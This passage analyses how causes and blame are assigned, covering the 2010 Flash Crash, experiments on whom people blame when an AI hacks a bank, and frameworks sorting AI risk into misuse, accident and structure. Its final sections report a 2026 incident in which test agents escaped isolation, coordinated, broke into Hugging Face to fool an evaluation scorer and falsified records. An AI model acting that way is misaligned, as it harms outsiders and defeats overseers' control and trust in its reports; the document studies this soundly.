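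The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because an average over mostly ordinary days could hide a larger effect during a panic. The estimate was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that Sarao's orders coincided with a fall that had other causes, but the same result would appear if spoofing did more damage that day than usual. The court's consent order gives a larger average fall, of just over one tick while his program was active. He chose when to switch it on, so this may partly reflect his timing. Even if his orders caused all of that fall, one tick is only about a two-hundredth of the crash.

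The timing also counts against calling Sarao the trigger. He had withdrawn his largest orders before the steepest part of the fall, while Waddell & Reed's program was still selling. But he continued a different kind of spoofing until 2:45, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that his earlier orders could already have frightened off buyers.

They also argue that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash even if he did help cause it. This matters for sentencing, because federal guidelines for fraud count only "reasonably foreseeable" financial harm, a limit much like the one the Privy Council adopted after the Sydney Harbour fire. The CFTC says he used the program on more than 400 trading days, and only one of them had a crash like this. Most of those days came after May 2010, however, so they are weak evidence of what he could have foreseen at the time. They also don't show that his orders made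 no difference on 6 May, because a short circuit can cause a house fire even though most short circuits don't.

### High-frequency traders who behaved as usual

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the three days before it, using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They divided the intermediaries into high-frequency traders and slower market makers. The market makers tended to buy when the price was falling and sell when it was rising, which steadies a market. The high-frequency traders did the opposite from second to second. When they bought, the price usually went up in the next second, which fits the theory that they react to news fast enough to take offers before slower traders can change them.

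During the crash, the relationship between prices and trading changed for market makers but not for high-frequency traders. The high-frequency traders' normal way of trading may still have made the fall worse once somebody started selling on this scale.

Kirilenko and his co-authors had worked for the CFTC in various roles, and the regulators based part of their official report on an early version of the paper. The study and the report therefore cannot count as independent support for each other.

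Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* gives a more openly structural explanation. Many of the firms buying from Waddell & Reed used similar algorithms, so they reacted similarly and pushed the price in the same direction, without any firm having to misbehave or make a mistake.

Aldrich and colleagues built a simple simulation of such a market. One agent stands for ordinary traders and buys or sells at random. Two others stand for high-frequency traders. If the price has dropped by two ticks or more over two periods, they sell to every buyer at the best price, then post new offers at lower prices. They do the reverse when the price rises. A run counts as a crash if the price moves by 5% within a minute. The simulation represents Waddell & Reed's order by making the ordinary trader somewhat more likely to sell.

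| Chance that an ordinary trader acts next | Runs with a crash, no large order | Runs with a crash, large order |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

In this model, reducing the ordinary traders' share from 80% to 60% has a much larger effect than adding the sell order at any level. But the modellers programmed the high-frequency traders to chase the price, and nobody knows which row best describes 6 May. The model also counts sudden rises as crashes. A large sell order would mostly cause falls, so the table probably understates the order's importance.

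### This crash, or crashes of this kind

Without Waddell & Reed's sell order, the crash probably would not have happened at 2:42. The order was many times larger than the intermediaries' usual holdings, and it was still running as the price collapsed. Another big seller might have caused something similar later that afternoon, but markets can be under severe stress without crashing. On 9 August 2011, for example, trading in the E-mini stayed orderly despite a similar price path and the contract's heaviest message traffic to date.

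The crash probably would have happened without Sarao. But Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that the market may have been so unstable that any of millions of actions could have triggered the crash. In that case Sarao might pass the but-for test, but so might many honest traders who sold at the wrong moment. They would all be factual causes that explain very little, like the driver who sped earlier in the day and later collided with a lorry.

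It is harder to imagine the crash without the market's structure than without a particular order. We can remove the order and leave everything else the same, but a market without high-frequency traders would need other intermediaries, who might also run out of money or become too afraid to trade. A better question is whether the crash would have happened if the intermediaries had been willing to hold more contracts, or if trading had paused sooner. It would probably have been milder, though no study cited here measures by how much.

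These answers are singular causal claims, about one afternoon. Philosophers distinguish them from general claims, which are about a type of event, and causes can rank differently in the two. The large order can explain why the crash came on 6 May and not 5 May, but the behaviour of high-frequency traders cannot, because it was much the same on both days. Their behaviour is a good candidate, however, for explaining why a market like this sometimes falls by 5% in minutes without any news, and the identity of the seller hardly matters to that general question.

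Suppose, with invented figures, that ten kinds of shock can each crash a fragile market, and that each does so on average once in 20 years, independently of the others. The market will then crash about once every two years, and the chance of at least one crash in five years is

1 − e^(−0.5 × 5) ≈ 92%.

Preventing one kind of shock entirely lowers this only to 89%, while making the market able to withstand half of all shocks lowers it to 71%. Yet after any crash, an investigator could truthfully say that it would not have happened without the shock that set it off.

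As at Bhopal, this arithmetic holds only if there are many possible triggers. The simulation suggests there are, since it produces crashes without an enormous order, but it is too simple to show how many kinds of shock a real market faces.

### What the regulators changed

The SEC adopted the first remedy before anyone had settled on a cause. Two weeks after the crash, SEC chair Mary Schapiro told a Senate committee that the agency was already preparing to pause trading in individual shares when their prices moved too far (Schapiro 2010). In June, the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. It extended the rule to more securities in September, before the joint report came out.

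These pauses fit the structural attribution because they work whether a fall begins with a careless order, a spoofer or genuine panic. A pause would have interrupted the slide in Accenture's shares at about $36 instead of letting the price reach one cent, but it would not have prevented the 5% fall in the index.

Regulators also shortened the time within which share trades made away from the exchanges could be reported without a warning label, from 90 seconds to 30 in November 2010 and 10 in 2013. Aldrich and colleagues found that, as the crash gathered speed, reports of some of these trades began to arrive late, so old prices appeared unlabelled among current ones. The market turned upwards only when the late reports stopped, about 15 seconds after the CME's pause. Automated traders may have withdrawn because the right price was no longer clear, or the reports may have been late because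 trading was so frantic. The data could not show which, but the shorter limit was worth introducing in either case.

The law against spoofing and the court's permanent ban on Sarao's trading both fit the misuse attribution. Congress passed the law in 2010, years before Sarao was charged. None of these changes required a large seller's program to take account of the price, although that was the clearest lesson of the regulators' report. Nor did Sarao's ban make intermediaries hold more contracts the next time somebody needed to sell 75,000. Aldrich and colleagues worried that prosecuting manipulators might come to seem an adequate substitute for redesigning the market.

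## Experiments on whom people name as the cause when an AI is in the chain

The jurors in the Key Largo case split responsibility 67 to 33 and never had to explain why. Psychologists study such judgements by giving people a short story, asking who caused the harm, and changing a detail for another group. Two researchers recently did this with a story in which an AI system hacks a bank. Their results are easier to interpret alongside what people say when the causal chain includes only people.

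### Chains of human acts

People usually give more weight to causes near the outcome. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, asked 90 people in the UK about a case in which Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica. Ben attacks her and she dies. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants on average rated Ben 89.9 and Adam 75.0 as causes of her death.

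Courts would not rank Adam and Ben this way. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, point out that courts generally treat someone who hires a killer as at least as culpable as the killer. If the but-for test distinguishes between them at all, it also gives more weight to Adam's role, because Ben would have had no reason to attack without him, whereas Adam could have hired somebody else.

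In another version of the story, Adam either wanted Veronica dead or only wanted Ben to "rough up" the victim. When Adam wanted her dead, people rated him and Ben almost equally, at 88.9 and 91.8. When he didn't, the gap was wider, with Adam at 80.3 and Ben at 95.4, and it made no difference whether Ben had meant to kill her. In the 2026 experiments, intention had a larger effect than position in the chain. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, had already found that people rate intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy.

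One version resembles *McKew v. Holland*, the case of the man with the weak leg on the steep staircase. Veronica survives the attack with a damaged leg, which later makes her fall down the stairs and die. Participants rated both attackers somewhat lower than when Ben killed her directly, but the average ratings stayed above 75. Unlike the House of Lords in McKew's case, participants did not treat the causal chain as broken, though Adam and Ben had behaved far worse than McKew's employer.

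People may name someone who broke a rule as the cause, even when another person acted later. In an experiment from *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014), two employees, Alice and Zoe, log in to their company's central computer. Nobody knows that it sends an empty email whenever two people are logged in at once. When one logged in after the other and neither broke a rule, about 44% of participants named only the later one as the cause of the email, and about 40% named both. When Zoe logged in first and broke a company rule by doing so, 62.7% named her alone and 14.7% named Alice alone.

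Position still affected people's answers, because 80.4% named Zoe alone when she broke the rule and the two logged in together. But the rule existed only to keep someone free to answer the phone, so a court that holds people liable only for the risks that made their conduct wrongful would have ignored it.

### What this means for Hart and Honoré

Summers argues that experiments of this kind strengthen the evidence for Hart and Honoré's theory of abnormality and free choice. Critics had complained that the two men relied on their own sense of how people talk. Psychologists have since tested one of their examples, in which someone drops a lit cigarette in bracken and a second person pours petrol on the flames just as they are dying. As Hart and Honoré predicted, participants gave more causal weight to a person who fanned the fire than to a wind that did the same.

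The experiments also changed the theory by showing that people's judgments about causes depend on what someone ought to have done as well as on what usually happens. Hart and Honoré had thought that common sense treats causation as a question of fact. Psychologists disagree about why norms matter. Some think people name a rule-breaker as the cause because it is easy to imagine that person following the rule and the harm not happening. Others think people first decide whom to blame and then name that person as the cause.

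If the second group is right, Summers warns, a judge who decides causation by "common sense" may be influenced by dislike of a defendant without noticing. He thinks it is too early to say which group is right. One of Reuter and colleagues' results is hard for the second group to explain. When two simultaneous logins deleted important customer emails and nobody had broken a rule, 43.2% of participants said neither employee had caused it, compared with 11.1% when the computer only sent an empty email. If participants were looking for a culprit, they should have named somebody more often when the outcome was bad.

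Summers also noted that, as of 2018, nobody had tested how people judge an act when pressure or duty limits the person's freedom. A similar question is how people judge an AI system that follows an order.

### One hack, two instructions

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with participants from the UK and the US. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI works out by itself that the best way is to hack into accounts at a bank, and customers lose millions. In a second version, Brown tells the AI to get the money by infiltrating the accounts.

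About 55 people read each version. When Brown asked only for money, they rated the AI at 79.5 as a cause and Brown at 50.9. When he ordered the hacking, they rated Brown at 82.0 and the AI at 62.2. The AI was the last link in the chain in both versions, since it broke into the accounts, but participants rated Brown, the earlier link, as the greater cause when the harmful intention was his.

Brown came out 20 points ahead of the AI, whereas in the story about Adam and Ben, intending the death only brought Adam level with Ben. Carro and Lagnado suggest that Ben could have refused, whereas people see an AI that follows an order as having little autonomy. This fits Hart and Honoré's idea that only a free act displaces an earlier cause, but the researchers did not ask participants whether they thought the AI could have refused.

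Participants also estimated how likely the hack would have been without each party. When Brown ordered it, their estimates were nearly the same without him (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22), so the but-for test cannot explain why they considered him so much more of a cause. When he asked only for money, they thought the hack was more likely to happen without him (41) than without the AI (19). But-for reasoning may therefore partly explain why they considered the AI more of a cause in that version.

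The wording probably exaggerates the contrast. The text calls Brown "a malicious user" in the version where he orders the hacking, and in the other it stresses that he never asked for a crime and that the AI "took the initiative". Intention and rule-breaking also changed together. When Brown asked only for money, only the AI broke the law, so that result could come from either factor. When he ordered the crime, both he and the AI took part in it, so rule-breaking alone does not explain his lead over the AI unless people think that rules do not bind an AI.

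In a third version, Brown only mentions his political ambitions, and the AI decides that money would increase its own influence. The ratings were 78.1 for the AI and 48.0 for Brown, almost the same as when he asked for money. When the AI chose the crime, whether it also chose the goal made no measurable difference.

The table gives the average causal ratings from this study and the three that followed.

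| Story | Party | Instruction to hack | Instruction to make money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | User, who gives the instruction | 82.0 | 50.9 |
| | AI, which hacks | 62.2 | 79.5 |
| Roles swapped | AI, which gives the instruction | 56.3 | 27.4 |
| | Human, who hacks | 84.4 | 92.7 |
| Developer added | User | 85.7 | 38.1 |
| | AI | 54.3 | 73.3 |
| | Developer | 77.9 | 81.8 |
| AI split in two | User | 88.7 | 25.0 |
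| | Language model, which plans | 51.8 | 68.7 |
| | Agentic tool, which hacks | 56.7 | 78.4 |

### When the AI gives the orders

The third study reversed the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and Brown doing the hacking. The ratings only partly switched with the roles, which means people considered more than the part each one played.

When the instruction was to hack, participants rated the human higher than the AI in both roles. The human got 82.0 for ordering the crime and 84.4 for carrying it out, while the AI got 56.3 for ordering it and 62.2 for carrying it out. The label "malicious" cannot fully explain the gap, because when the roles were swapped, the story described the AI as "rogue" and Brown as just "a citizen".

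When the instruction was only to make money, whoever decided on the crime got the higher rating, but the margin was much larger when the human decided. Brown scored 92.7 for choosing to hack, and the AI that had prompted him scored 27.4. People seem to think that if a man robs a bank after a vague suggestion from a chatbot, the robbery is almost entirely his own doing. A jury that agreed would be hard to persuade in a case like the Florida State University suit, unless the plaintiff could show that the chatbot had done more than that.

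### A developer who ignored the tests or skipped them

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could find weak points in banking and suggest attacks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where he asks for money, the developer had not tested the system properly. Brown had also gone grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it.

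Participants rated the developer at 77.9 in the first version and 81.8 in the second, although the developer was far from the hack and did not intend it. Neither rating differed significantly from that of the other top-rated party, which was Brown in the version where he gave the order and the AI in the version where he did not.

Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings. Brown's fell from 50.9 to 38.1 when he had asked only for money, even though he now had the extra fault of leaving the AI alone. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, since the maker drew blame away from the nearest human. However, the developer was plainly at fault in the story, because proper tests could have anticipated the failure. When Brown had ordered the crime, adding the developer did not lower his causal rating.

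California's AB 316 bars both developers and users from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Judging by these ratings, participants seemed to accept something like that defence for a user who had asked for nothing illegal, but not for the developer.

The results give mixed support to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability gives developers a reason not to look for risks. Participants gave the developer similar ratings for causation and blame whether it skipped the tests or ignored their results. But they rated the harm as much less foreseeable to the developer when it skipped the tests (61.7 against 80.8), and negligence law depends heavily on foreseeability. The comparison is rough because Brown's conduct also differed between the two stories.

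Other research may help explain why the developer scored so highly in both. Three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* found that people rate someone with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than someone without it who does the same thing, even if neither meant any harm. It is easier to imagine how the knowledgeable person could have prevented the outcome. People probably expect a developer to know its own product.

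When the story included the developer, participants rated the likelihood that the hack would have happened without Brown at 59 out of 100, even when he had ordered it. They may have reasoned that another criminal would soon have used a system released in that state. If so, they gave Brown their highest causal rating even though they thought the hack would probably have happened without him.

The story also includes a more distal cause, the developer's wish to outpace its competitors. But participants could rate only the user, the AI and the developer, so the study cannot show whether they would have traced the hack back to competition if asked.

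### Dividing the AI into parts

In the last study, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants rated the tool higher than the model that directed it, much as they had rated Ben higher than Adam. The text described the tool as acting "autonomously", which may have raised its rating.

Brown's own rating changed more, falling to 25.0, about half of what it had been when the AI was a single system. His request was the same, and participants could give every party 100. Carro and Lagnado think that people spread responsibility more thinly when a story has more parties in it. If that holds outside the laboratory, an investigator could make a user look less important by listing the components of an AI system separately. This would not help a user who had ordered the crime, since Brown's rating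 stayed high, at 88.7, in the version where he did so.

### From ratings to verdicts

All five studies used one story, about stolen money, and people might judge differently if someone had died. The samples were small, with 50 people in the first study and about 160 in each of the others, divided between versions. Some comparisons, such as the fall in Brown's rating, are between groups recruited for different studies. Participants also disagreed a lot. When Brown ordered the hacking, the standard deviation of the AI's rating was about 30 points on a 100-point scale.

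Lagnado is also an author of the experiments on Adam and Ben, so it would be useful for other laboratories to repeat them. Results from other settings vary. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one driving study in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human had both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

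Unlike participants in these experiments, who read a few paragraphs alone and reported a number, jurors hear both sides, receive instructions on the law and have to agree on a decision that costs somebody money. They also cannot make an AI pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* therefore compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after the researchers remove the AI from the list of parties. It also describes an earlier survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines had caused but expected developers to pay more, so a high causal rating for the AI may do little to protect the company that built it.

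## Misuse, accident and structure: what the three categories of AI risk record

Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments could rate the user, the AI and the developer separately, and they often gave high ratings to more than one. People who classify AI risks usually have to choose a single label, typically misuse, accident or structural risk. Two political scientists added the third label because they thought the other two left something out.

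### The last step in the chain

In 2019, most discussions of AI risk used only two labels, misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in an essay that year that both labels tend to direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. As a result, they thought, governments write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culpable individuals, but overlook chances to intervene earlier.

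They also argued that a technology can cause harm when nobody misuses it and it works exactly as designed. Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies needed railways to mobilise, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn the crisis of 1914 into a general war, even though many of the decisions were defensive. Scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered. If they did matter, neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes their role, because the trains ran as planned.

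Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained the difference by asking what each kind of analyst would change. Someone thinking about misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives or access, and someone thinking about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Both expect that changing one agent would greatly reduce the chance of harm, while someone thinking about structure assumes that it would often leave the risk about the same. With an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

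This test concerns the level of risk, not a particular event. There was probably a statesman in 1914 whose different choice would have prevented war that summer. The structural claim is that another crisis could have ended the same way under the same mobilization timetables. The ranking of the Flash Crash's causes likewise depended on whether the question was about that one afternoon or about crashes of that kind.

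"About where it was" is also a matter of degree. Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies each have a 10% chance of causing a certain kind of disaster in a given year, independently of each other. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If one company becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls from 41% to 34%. If 50 companies shared the same total risk equally, making one of them perfectly safe would lower the chance only to about 40%. If a single company carried all the risk, making it perfectly safe would eliminate the risk. The same carelessness can therefore pass or fail the test depending on how many other companies are equally careless. Competition may keep the risk higher than these figures, because less careful rivals can take over the business that a careful company gives up.

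The essay describes how AI and the environment in which people make decisions can affect each other. If AI helped a country find its enemy's hidden missiles, for example, both sides would be under pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The environment can also change how people build AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage.

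### One fraud, sorted three ways

Do "misuse" and "accident" describe the last step before the harm? Suppose a fraudster uses an AI system to imitate a company director's voice, phones a clerk and asks for an urgent payment. The clerk is fooled and sends the money. The company lets any clerk send any sum without calling back to check.

| Sorting rule | Link chosen | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest event | The clerk's payment | None: the clerk made an honest mistake, and the AI did what its user wanted |
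| The nearest agent at fault | The fraudster | Misuse |
| The link best worth changing | The company's payment rule | Structural, if competition to pay quickly keeps the rule in place |

Nearly everyone would call this misuse, although the fraudster is not the last link in the causal chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of misuse similarly include fake audio and video in phishing, which usually does no harm until a victim responds. People seem to apply the term "misuse" by the rule Rasmussen described for assigning responsibility, tracing causes back past those who were deceived to someone who chose to do wrong. That person can even come before the AI in the chain, since participants in the bank-hacking experiment rated a user who ordered the crime above the AI that committed it.

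"Accident" is closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, because people who use the word in their sense look at what the system did just before the harm. "Structural" mostly follows the third rule, because people who use it want to know which change would reduce the risk. The three labels therefore address different questions, and all three can apply to one event, as they do to the Flash Crash. The rules can also give the same result. If someone builds a drone to kill a neighbour and it does, the builder is the nearest agent at fault and probably also the person it would have been best to stop.

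This corrects their first claim without refuting it, since an analyst who stops at the fraudster still overlooks the payment rule. But people already look back along the chain and stop when they find someone to blame, so simply telling them to look further back may not help.

The earlier cases give mixed support to their claim that policy follows the label. After the Tempe crash, federal investigators put the operator first among the causes but addressed most of their recommendations to regulators. After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced pauses in trading before settling on a cause. In both cases, however, prosecutors charged an individual. The label may influence whom governments punish more than how they try to prevent the next disaster, though two cases are too few to be confident of that.

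### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected mainly to treating the two words as if they covered every case. He argued that companies will by default deploy AI negligently, because much of the harm falls on other people. He thought that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. Calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm.

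Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people often do assign blame when they call a product's failure an "accident". They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" was the term that sounded as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

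Other commenters disagreed about how people ordinarily use the word "accident". Olivier Coutu wrote that people who work on road safety are giving it up because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Steven Byrnes replied that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Both are right about some investigators. The nuclear advisers who examined Chernobyl called it an accident while blaming first the operators and then the designers, but a senior member of the board that investigated the Tempe crash thought it too predictable to be called an accident.

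Byrnes and Rob Bensinger cared more about the distinction than about the word "accident". Byrnes wanted to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He wrote that people new to the subject tend to assume he means the second, even after he has told them many times that he means the first. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

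If someone tries to become a dictator with the help of an AI and loses control of it, Bensinger would classify this as an accident, because the person's intentions make no difference once the AI is out of control. That makes sense for an engineer who wants to know what the AI will do next. But those intentions would matter a great deal to a prosecutor, or to anyone deciding who should have access to such a system.

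Much of this argument depends on whether one separates intending a harm from foreseeing it. Under a related forum post, a commenter borrowed a scale of five grades from the law:

- **Intent:** the person wants the result.
- **Oblique intent:** the person knows that it will follow as a side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knows that it may follow.
- **Negligence:** the person does not know, but should.
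- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

Byrnes and Bensinger use "accident" for every grade below the first, from a known side effect to pure bad luck. Krueger uses it only for the last grade, pure bad luck. A researcher trying to control an AI may need only Byrnes and Bensinger's distinction, but a court will usually need Krueger's.

One commenter proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Bensinger objected that machine-learning researchers who don't feel reckless at work would decide the word doesn't apply to them. The legal grades of negligence partly avoid this problem, because a person can be negligent without noticing anything wrong.

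The scale measures degrees of fault, so it leaves out structural risk, which comes from incentives. If a company is reckless because its rivals are, competitive pressure explains its recklessness but does not excuse it. Shah's worry that the term "structural" frees everyone from blame is justified only if people treat such an explanation as an excuse.

### A way of looking, or a kind of risk

It is also unclear whether structural risk is a separate kind of risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author describe it primarily as a perspective on any risk. For example, pressure to publish can lead researchers to release models that other people then misuse. They argue that if structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk from AI is structural. Krueger recommended their post as a good primer, but began his own by saying that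 the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural.

Krueger's claim could make sense if each cause is measured the way engineers measure the importance of events in a fault tree, by how much of the risk would disappear without it. For structure, this is the share of the risk that would disappear if companies had different incentives, which would be very hard to estimate. Malicious users and engineering mistakes can be measured in the same way. If most disasters need more than one of these causes, the three shares will add up to more than 100%. Structure could then contribute to most of the risk without reducing the share due to accidents.

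Whittlestone and a co-author still found two narrower categories useful, one of which is AI risks with structural causes. The clearest example is a future in which competent, well-meaning people hand more and more control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind their economic or military rivals. Nobody is malicious or careless in this case, so neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes it.

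The third category, structure, contains harms whose last step may not involve AI, such as a nuclear war that began because AI had made hidden missiles easier to find. Someone who sorted disasters by proximate cause would record this war under nuclear weapons and leave out AI. This is probably the strongest reason for having a third category.

One of the two authors later wrote, in reply to a comment, that the categories now seemed mostly to add confusing abstraction. The author added that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often all of them together, and that it is unclear how one would decide which was "mostly" responsible.

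Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) extends the structural view by treating misuse and accidents as products of a larger social and technical system. This is hard to deny, and the budget cuts at Bhopal and the secrecy around Chernobyl's control rods would both fit. But if every risk is structural in this sense, the term is no use for sorting risks and serves only as a reminder to look for earlier causes.

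### Four categories, and how well people can apply them

Another well-known scheme divides catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs, whose proximate causes it describes as intentional, environmental, accidental and internal respectively. If a race leads a company to neglect security, thieves steal its model, and a terrorist uses the model in an attack, the race is several steps away from the deaths. "Proximate" therefore cannot mean here that each cause is close to the harm in the chain of events. The scheme has one advantage over the triad, which is that it gives organisations their own category. The triad classes a chemical plant disaster as an accident whether it resulted from bad management or from an unforeseeable fault in a well-run plant.

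Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), with Shah as lead author, explicitly sorts risks by the precautions they call for into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A developer can guard against misuse by hostile users by restricting access to dangerous abilities. Misalignment, in which a model knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, calls for different training and for monitoring the model. Mistakes, in which the model does not know that it is causing harm, call for ordinary testing and caution. The paper splits "accident" into misalignment and mistakes because they need different precautions. Shah and his colleagues acknowledge that the four groups overlap and do not cover every risk.

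These schemes are useful only if people can apply them, and the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks compiled from earlier lists, suggests that this can be hard. Its coders recorded whether a person or an AI system causes each risk, and whether the cause is intentional. In the original 2024 version, which had 777 risks from 43 lists, they attributed 51% to AI systems, 34% to people and 15% to "other". They coded 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional, and could not assign either label to the other 27% or so.

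More than a quarter of the risks were described without a clear intent, even though the writers could have stated one. Someone coding a real incident has to infer intent from evidence, and sometimes, as at Bhopal, there is not enough evidence to determine it.

These figures do not measure whether two coders would agree. Measuring that would require two people to code the same risks separately, and a correction for chance agreement. Two people who assigned intent at random in those proportions would agree about a third of the time (0.35² + 0.37² + 0.27² ≈ 0.33), so an agreement rate of 50% would be only about 17 percentage points better than chance.

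### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Agents running on those models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

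OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. They were among roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

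Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They soon found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got those answers and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to get around.

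OpenAI had earlier given a different account. In a statement quoted by City & State PA (2026), it said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions and had looked for "secret information that it could use to cheat the evaluation". Hugging Face also thought the agents wanted test answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The accounts overlap because, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a shorter post with the same title as the report, the agents' other motives included finding solutions to particular tasks.

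METR could read about 1,300 transcripts in which agents had written out their reasoning as they worked, a kind of evidence about intent that investigators at Bhopal could never have obtained. However, what a model writes may not be what drives its behaviour. The transcripts were also so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under study had falsified part of the record, though METR saw this only on a small scale.

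The agents' motive affects how to prevent another attack, but not the category. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, whether the agents were after answers or the scorer. A company that believed its agents wanted answers would guard the answers more closely. One that accepted METR's finding would also want to remove impossible tasks from the test and consider what agents believe about how it will score them.

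Under the first sorting rule, the break-in was an accident, because the nearest event was an intrusion by agents that behaved in a way their developer did not intend.

The second rule can't be applied until one decides whether an AI agent can be at fault. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. A human employee who did that would be to blame, and someone who judged an agent the same way would attribute the attack to the agents. Someone who thinks that only people can be at fault would trace it back to OpenAI. The triad has no good label for wrongdoing by an agent, because misuse means that a person uses an AI system wrongly.

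Several causes fit the third rule. OpenAI could have isolated the agents better, watched them more closely or repaired the test, and regulators could have required all developers to do these things. Which was most worth changing depends on cost and on what each change would have achieved. METR could not have judged this, because its agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration but excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. Rasmussen listed three places where an analyst usually stops, and this agreement added another. METR's list of causes therefore leaves out safeguards, but this is not evidence that they were adequate.

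METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledged that it had tried not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but stood by its conclusions. It has also proposed that companies log such incidents and investigate the worst of them more deeply, with the agents' "motives" as one of the main subjects, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigation that stopped at those motives would follow the second rule, with the AI as the culprit. To improve the system, investigators would also have to examine the training and the test that produced the motives.

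### California goes further back

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes protections when experimenting with its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, as Xinhua reports from the complaint. No court has yet tested these allegations.

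Bonta traces the attack to a culture that he says puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that he said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". He is applying the second sorting rule, with only people and companies as candidates for blame.

California's case against OpenAI is compatible with nearly everything METR found, because METR studied why the agents attacked, while California wants to establish who should have prevented it. Bonta accuses OpenAI of recklessness when he says that it knew its models were dangerous, and of something nearer to negligence when he says that it missed warning signs. Either charge could be true of an event classified as an accident. Krueger feared that the word "accident" would hide this kind of fault, but OpenAI has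 been sued anyway.

OpenAI could hardly have foreseen that its agents would attack a company because of a check that did not exist. That might not help it in a negligence case, because courts that follow the *Wagon Mound* rule ask only whether the kind of damage was foreseeable. That is easier to show when agents that have learned to hack then hack an outsider than it was for the exploding lamp.

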